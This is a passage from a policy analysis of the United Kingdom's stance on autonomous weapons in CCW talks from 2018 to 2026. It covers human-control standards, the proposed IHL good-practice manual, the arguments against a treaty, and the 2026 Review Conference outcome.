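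In the 2022 paper, the government replied that it would deal with ethics through good practice at each stage of a weapon's life, so that ethics did not become "an intangible catch-all". This suits problems such as research methods or command accountability, but it does not answer the objection that these weapons should never be used against people. The paper does include the Martens clause, a long-standing provision that invokes "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" to protect people in cases the treaties do not cover. Some delegations in 2019 thought certain autonomous weapons were incompatible with those principles. The clause gives the moral objection some basis in existing law, but states have not agreed on what it forbids in the case of autonomous weapons.

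The UK also argues that autonomy could protect civilians by improving the timing of decisions and the information behind them. The campaigners asked for examples of this in their 2020 letter. The Ministry of Defence (2021) restated the benefit in its reply without giving any examples.

### A changing standard of human control

The same letter included a question about a remark by the head of the armed forces, General Sir Nick Carter, that a future army of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots. The ministry answered on 4 January 2021 that policy had not changed. It said British weapons would "always be under human control" and none would be capable of attacking targets without it.

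This was stricter than the older pledge not to develop "fully autonomous" weapons, which defined the term so narrowly that a system had to be capable of understanding a commander's higher-level intent. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to Parliament, quotes the American definition, which covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated. The radar weapon meets the American definition but would not have met the British one, because it cannot understand a commander's intent.

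In November 2021, a minister told the House of Lords that the UK remained unconvinced by calls for a binding instrument. The next speaker complained that the government was at odds with nearly 70 countries in refusing to rule out autonomous weapons (Parallel Parliament, 2021).

The policy published with the Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy in 2022 adopted a different test. It deemed a system unacceptable if it identified, selected and attacked targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". UK Stop Killer Robots' *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* welcomed the policy for recognising that there was some limit and for dropping the old definition. It also pointed out that the policy did not mention duration, area or target profiles, or say whether machines might target people.

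The change was partly an improvement, because the new test could apply to existing weapons, which the old definition of full autonomy hardly did. But "involvement" is a weaker word than "control", and the policy omitted the specific limits that had made the earlier British position useful.

The 2024 paper partly fixed this. Under it, human involvement must produce "meaningful human control" sufficient to satisfy British policy, ethical principles and IHL. The paper lists factors that affect how much involvement is appropriate, including time, the environment and the risks of the system's behaviour, but it still sets no independent measure. On this account, the law is sufficient because people remain appropriately involved, and their involvement is appropriate when it satisfies the law. A commander who sent the radar weapon out for three days could claim to have met the standard, and the published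 wording sets no limit in hours or kilometres that a critic could cite in response.

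## Putting the principles into practice instead of making new law

The UK held that existing law already covered autonomous weapons. On that view, governments mainly needed to help their armed forces apply it, which British officials called "operationalising" the guiding principles. They wanted states to collect non-binding practical guidance and examples of good practice and arrange them by stage of a weapon's life, from the decision to develop it to its use in battle.

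The UK had been moving towards this approach for some time. In its October 2018 statement, *UNGA 73 First Committee*, the UK government looked forward to GGE work on guiding principles, industry standards and existing legal frameworks. By March 2020, as Moyes noted, it also saw possible merit in a code of conduct.

Other governments also spoke of "operationalising" the principles. Kārkliņš, who was to chair the 2020 talks, invited every state to comment on how to do so at the national level, and UNODA lists a Brazilian working paper from that year titled *Operationalizing the Guiding Principles*. Brazil thought existing law inadequate, so a government could want both practical guidance and new law, whereas the UK offered guidance in place of new law.

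### The British papers of 2020

The UK answered Kārkliņš with a commentary dated 1 September 2020. In it, the UK said the GGE could make real progress on human control, and proposed involving industry more closely in the talks. British campaigners discussed the commentary in their November letter to the defence secretary, which the organisation Article 36 published. They also quoted a British proposal for a "compendium of good practice".

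The UK Ministry of Defence described the plan most clearly in its January 2021 reply. States would assess how people and machines interact at every stage of a weapon's life and exchange good practice "mapped against this lifecycle". Such guidance would give engineers and officers clearer direction than principle (c), which sets no minimum for that interaction.

On 18 November 2020 the UK added an expert paper, *The human role in autonomous warfare*, on the type and degree of human involvement. It warned that the paper "should not be read as a formal representation of UK policy", so the paper is weaker evidence of the government's position than the commentary. Laura Bruun, who wrote the SIPRI yearbook's chapter on the 2020 talks, records that the UK and the United States preferred the term "human–machine teaming" to "human control". By January, though, the ministry was using "human control"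 in a letter.

The campaigners had asked for specific examples of good practice, such as case studies of how armed forces control the sensor-based weapons they already have, but the ministry gave none. This is a practical weakness in the plan, because a compendium depends on what governments are willing to publish. Chile and Switzerland complained at the September 2020 session that states disclosed too little about their legal reviews of weapons.

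### Six points of agreement

Before that session, Kārkliņš identified six points that recurred in the states' written comments. As Bruun reports them:

- IHL applies to LAWS and regulates their use.
- The guiding principles apply throughout a weapon's life.
- States must do more work to determine what type and extent of human involvement or control the law requires.
- States need national measures to ensure that they can use these weapons lawfully.
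- In legal reviews, states must pay particular attention to the unique characteristics of the technology.
- The CCW remains the appropriate framework for the subject.

The list suited the UK, which was proposing national measures across a weapon's whole life. None of the six points calls for a treaty. But states had agreed only that human involvement, the most contested subject, needed more work. Finland and France considered the principles ready to apply at the national level, while the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, wanted to develop them further.

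### A manual for each stage of a weapon's life

The UK set out its plan in most detail in 2022, when it proposed that the GGE commission a document or manual on applying IHL. It named three models in its working paper: the Montreux Document, the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations and the San Remo Manual on armed conflict at sea. Independent experts wrote the Tallinn and San Remo manuals. The manual the UK proposed would belong to the GGE, which would give it more authority but would also let any state block a passage.

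The outline consists mostly of questions. The table applies some of them to the invented weapon that searches for air-defence radars.

| Stage | Question in the British outline | What it would mean for the radar weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Political direction | How should states develop their policies? | Ministers decide whether the armed forces need a weapon that finds its own radars |
| Research and development | How do teams identify necessary constraints? | Designers decide which signals may trigger an attack |
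| Testing | What is an acceptable failure rate? | Testers decide how often the weapon may mistake an airport radar for a military one |
| Training | What level of understanding is acceptable? | Operators learn what else in the area could trigger the weapon |
| Legal review | Does machine learning make a new review necessary? | Lawyers decide whether to review the weapon again after it learns new signals |
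| Use | Are operational limits needed? | The commander decides between two hours and three days |
| Analysis | How do armed forces assess the damage? | Staff compare what the weapon hit with what the commander intended |

A treaty would probably leave out much of this. An acceptable failure rate depends on the weapon and where it is used, and engineers need more specific advice than a treaty article can give. The UK left all the answers to the states, however, and called its outline a "handrail" for their discussions. Where states could not agree, the manual could list their different practices, as long as each was meant to ensure compliance with IHL. A government might then find several failure rates in the manual and adopt the most lenient.

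The UK also suggested ways to organise the writing. Volunteer states could form a sub-group for each heading, or governments could send written contributions. An independent group of perhaps 15 to 20 specialists could advise on the real-world effects of autonomy, though its advice would not bind the GGE. The UK warned that working only in GGE meetings would "severely restrict the speed" of the project.

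### The American version

The United States took nearly the same line in September 2020, and supplied more of the answers. In the United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), it drafted conclusions for the GGE to adopt. For principle (c), it proposed that:

- engineers test a weapon before it enters service, to check that it performs as anticipated
- armed forces train operators and certify that they can use the weapon according to the rules
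- designers provide a clear interface, with feedback on the system's status and simple procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.

The British limits on target profile, area and duration restrict what a weapon may do after launch. The American measures for principle (c) mainly concern whether the weapon reliably carries out the commander's intent, though elsewhere in the commentary the United States suggested monitoring a weapon in operation and equipping it to destroy or deactivate itself.

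The United States does not regard the review requirement in Additional Protocol I as customary law, but it described in detail how it conducts legal reviews. For example, lawyers should advise early in development and look at a weapon again when engineers modify it or commanders want to use it in a new way. The approach the UK favoured was useful here because a state that accepts no treaty duty to review weapons offered its methods for others to copy, though it remains free to change them.

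The United States explained its opposition to a treaty in *Possible options for addressing the humanitarian and international security challenges* (2020). It considered existing law "robust and coherent" and feared that new technology would make codified conclusions obsolete. It preferred formats that states could keep refining, and wanted states to settle the substance before choosing a legal form.

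One conclusion the United States proposed to the GGE was that unintended harm to civilians from accidents or equipment malfunctions "is not a violation of IHL as such". The law generally judges commanders on what they knew at the time, but with a weapon that selects its own targets, a malfunction could be the main danger to civilians. Testing would reduce the risk, but because it would only be recommended, a government that did too little of it would not have broken the law for that reason alone.

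### The British case against a treaty

In its October 2018 statement, the UK government opposed any legal instrument or ban "that would prejudice legitimate technological advances". Read literally, this leaves room for a treaty without that effect. The Ministry of Defence used a similar condition in January 2021, when it said that a binding instrument would be "counterproductive" if it hampered technology that could help armed forces comply with IHL. There is little sign that the UK had such a treaty in mind. According to Bruun, the UK joined Australia, India, Israel and the United States in 2020 in arguing that a legally binding instrument would be counterproductive because of the benefits they saw in these weapons.

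The worry about innovation is reasonable, since civilian and military systems share much of their software. But a treaty can restrict one use of a technology without restricting others. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers did not stop armed forces from using lasers to measure distances or guide bombs.

The UK later put more weight on the speed of change. In 2022 it presented the manual as a way to address concerns while "preserving space for the legitimate development of AI", and in 2023 it warned about outdated bans. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) had already suggested a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Such a duty governs what armed forces do, so the drafters would not have to predict how the technology would develop.

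Guidance is easier to update than a treaty only if states can agree on the updates. The CCW's states took a year to add principle (c), and one government could delay a revised manual as easily as a revised treaty. States could update national guidance without each other's agreement, but it could differ from country to country.

By early 2024 the government had a third argument, based on security. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* reports that the government rejected a House of Lords committee's recommendation to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. The government said that using a definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems would threaten "UK Defence interests", and at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine.

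This is the most serious of the three arguments. Britain could join a treaty and give up weapons that Russia kept. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the government's other claim in the same reply, that existing law already prohibits the irresponsible behaviour that worried the committee. A treaty that banned only unlawful conduct would require the UK to give up very little. The security argument makes sense if a treaty would also ban weapons the UK considers lawful and might want.

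### The campaigners' reply

In May 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots repeated Moyes's point that the principles were never "an end in themselves". The American delegation disagreed, saying that states had meant their 2019 endorsement to begin a broader process with meaningful outcomes. The campaigners have the better argument about the GGE, because its mandate also required recommendations. But the mandate did not prevent governments from applying the principles at home in the meantime.

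The campaigners accepted that good practice, such as codes of conduct, declarations and greater transparency, had value. But they thought it was not enough without a treaty, and that states might do some of this work better once they had one. In their letter to the defence secretary, they asked the UK to treat its compendium as a tool for discussing additional rules.

The treaty the campaigners proposed overlaps considerably with British ideas. It would oblige states to ensure that operators understand a weapon before activating it, and could set standards of reliability and limits on time and area. The UK raised most of the same subjects in its outline for the manual. The campaigners also wanted to ban weapons that target people, however much control the operator has, which a manual on existing law could not do.

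A binding treaty would give states a common standard to cite against one another, and the campaigners expected a clear prohibition to create a stigma. But the treaty would not guarantee compliance, and states that did not join could ignore it. A compendium of good practice might reach more armed forces sooner, but a government under military pressure could set it aside without breaking a promise.

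### From the manual to a common draft

The GGE did not adopt the British manual. In 2023 the UK joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States in proposing draft articles. Treaties are usually written in this form, but the UK presented the proposal as an examination of existing IHL. It told the GGE that this approach would show states which uses of autonomy were acceptable in which circumstances, and that expert groups, shared good practice and a set of positive measures could follow. In another statement that year, the UK said that its own practice was to build in accountability throughout a weapon's life.

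States did not adopt the draft articles either. At their 2023 meeting, the High Contracting Parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures. The instrument could be a protocol or a political declaration. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair developed a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations commented. The UK was now helping to write a text that could become law, although the UK had not agreed that it should.

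In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and were ready to begin them within the CCW, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). France and Germany were among them. The organisation Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* records that the UK was not. In 2020, France had been among the states that resisted starting treaty negotiations, and it also thought the principles were ready for national use. Its change of position suggests that a government can put the principles into practice and later decide it also wants negotiations.

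The UK did not criticise the rolling text. In May 2025 it had helped lead a joint statement that called the CCW the "best opportunity" for progress. On 13 November, Doughty (2025), a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in *Autonomous Weapons* that the GGE was the appropriate forum because it was inclusive, expert and based on consensus, and that the UK wanted agreement on "appropriate norms and standards". He did not say whether these should be legally binding.

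The CCW parties met for 31 minutes the same week. They skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, and approved dates for 2026. In a working paper dated 21 November, the United Kingdom (2025) said it was disappointed that the meeting had dealt only with administrative matters. It praised a "significant step change" in the GGE's discussions and said that the rolling text offered the best opportunity to fulfil the mandate.

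The British paper and the Brazilian statement support the same draft, but the 42 states wanted to negotiate from it, while the UK wanted to use it for "further discussions and deliberations", particularly on how to characterise the weapons and how IHL applies to them. The UK had been raising these questions since at least 2022.

### The sessions and conference of 2026

The GGE had two sessions left under its mandate, on 2–6 March and 31 August–4 September 2026. Reaching Critical Will reported beforehand that the chair planned to skip the general debate in March, take comments on each part of the text and then focus on the disagreements. He urged delegations not to introduce new ideas and hoped to send a finished text to the Review Conference in November.

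Support for negotiations grew. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, including 66 parties to the CCW. That is just over half of the convention's parties, well short of consensus. The campaign also counted 130 countries in favour of some kind of binding instrument.

On 16 November, the day the Review Conference opened, Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the United States would probably oppose negotiations on a binding treaty. Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's director, said about a dozen governments opposed a binding instrument, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

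After the dispute with Russia over the word "negotiate", the parties agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules, and gave the experts two years to draw up a text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), the parties left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stressed the lack of a specific mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

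Searches found no British statement from the conference and no evidence of whether the UK had joined the states that were ready to negotiate. The working paper and the ministerial answer of November 2025 are therefore the best evidence of the UK's position. The decision is compatible with both, because states will continue drafting inside the CCW and the UK can take part without saying whether it would accept the result as law.
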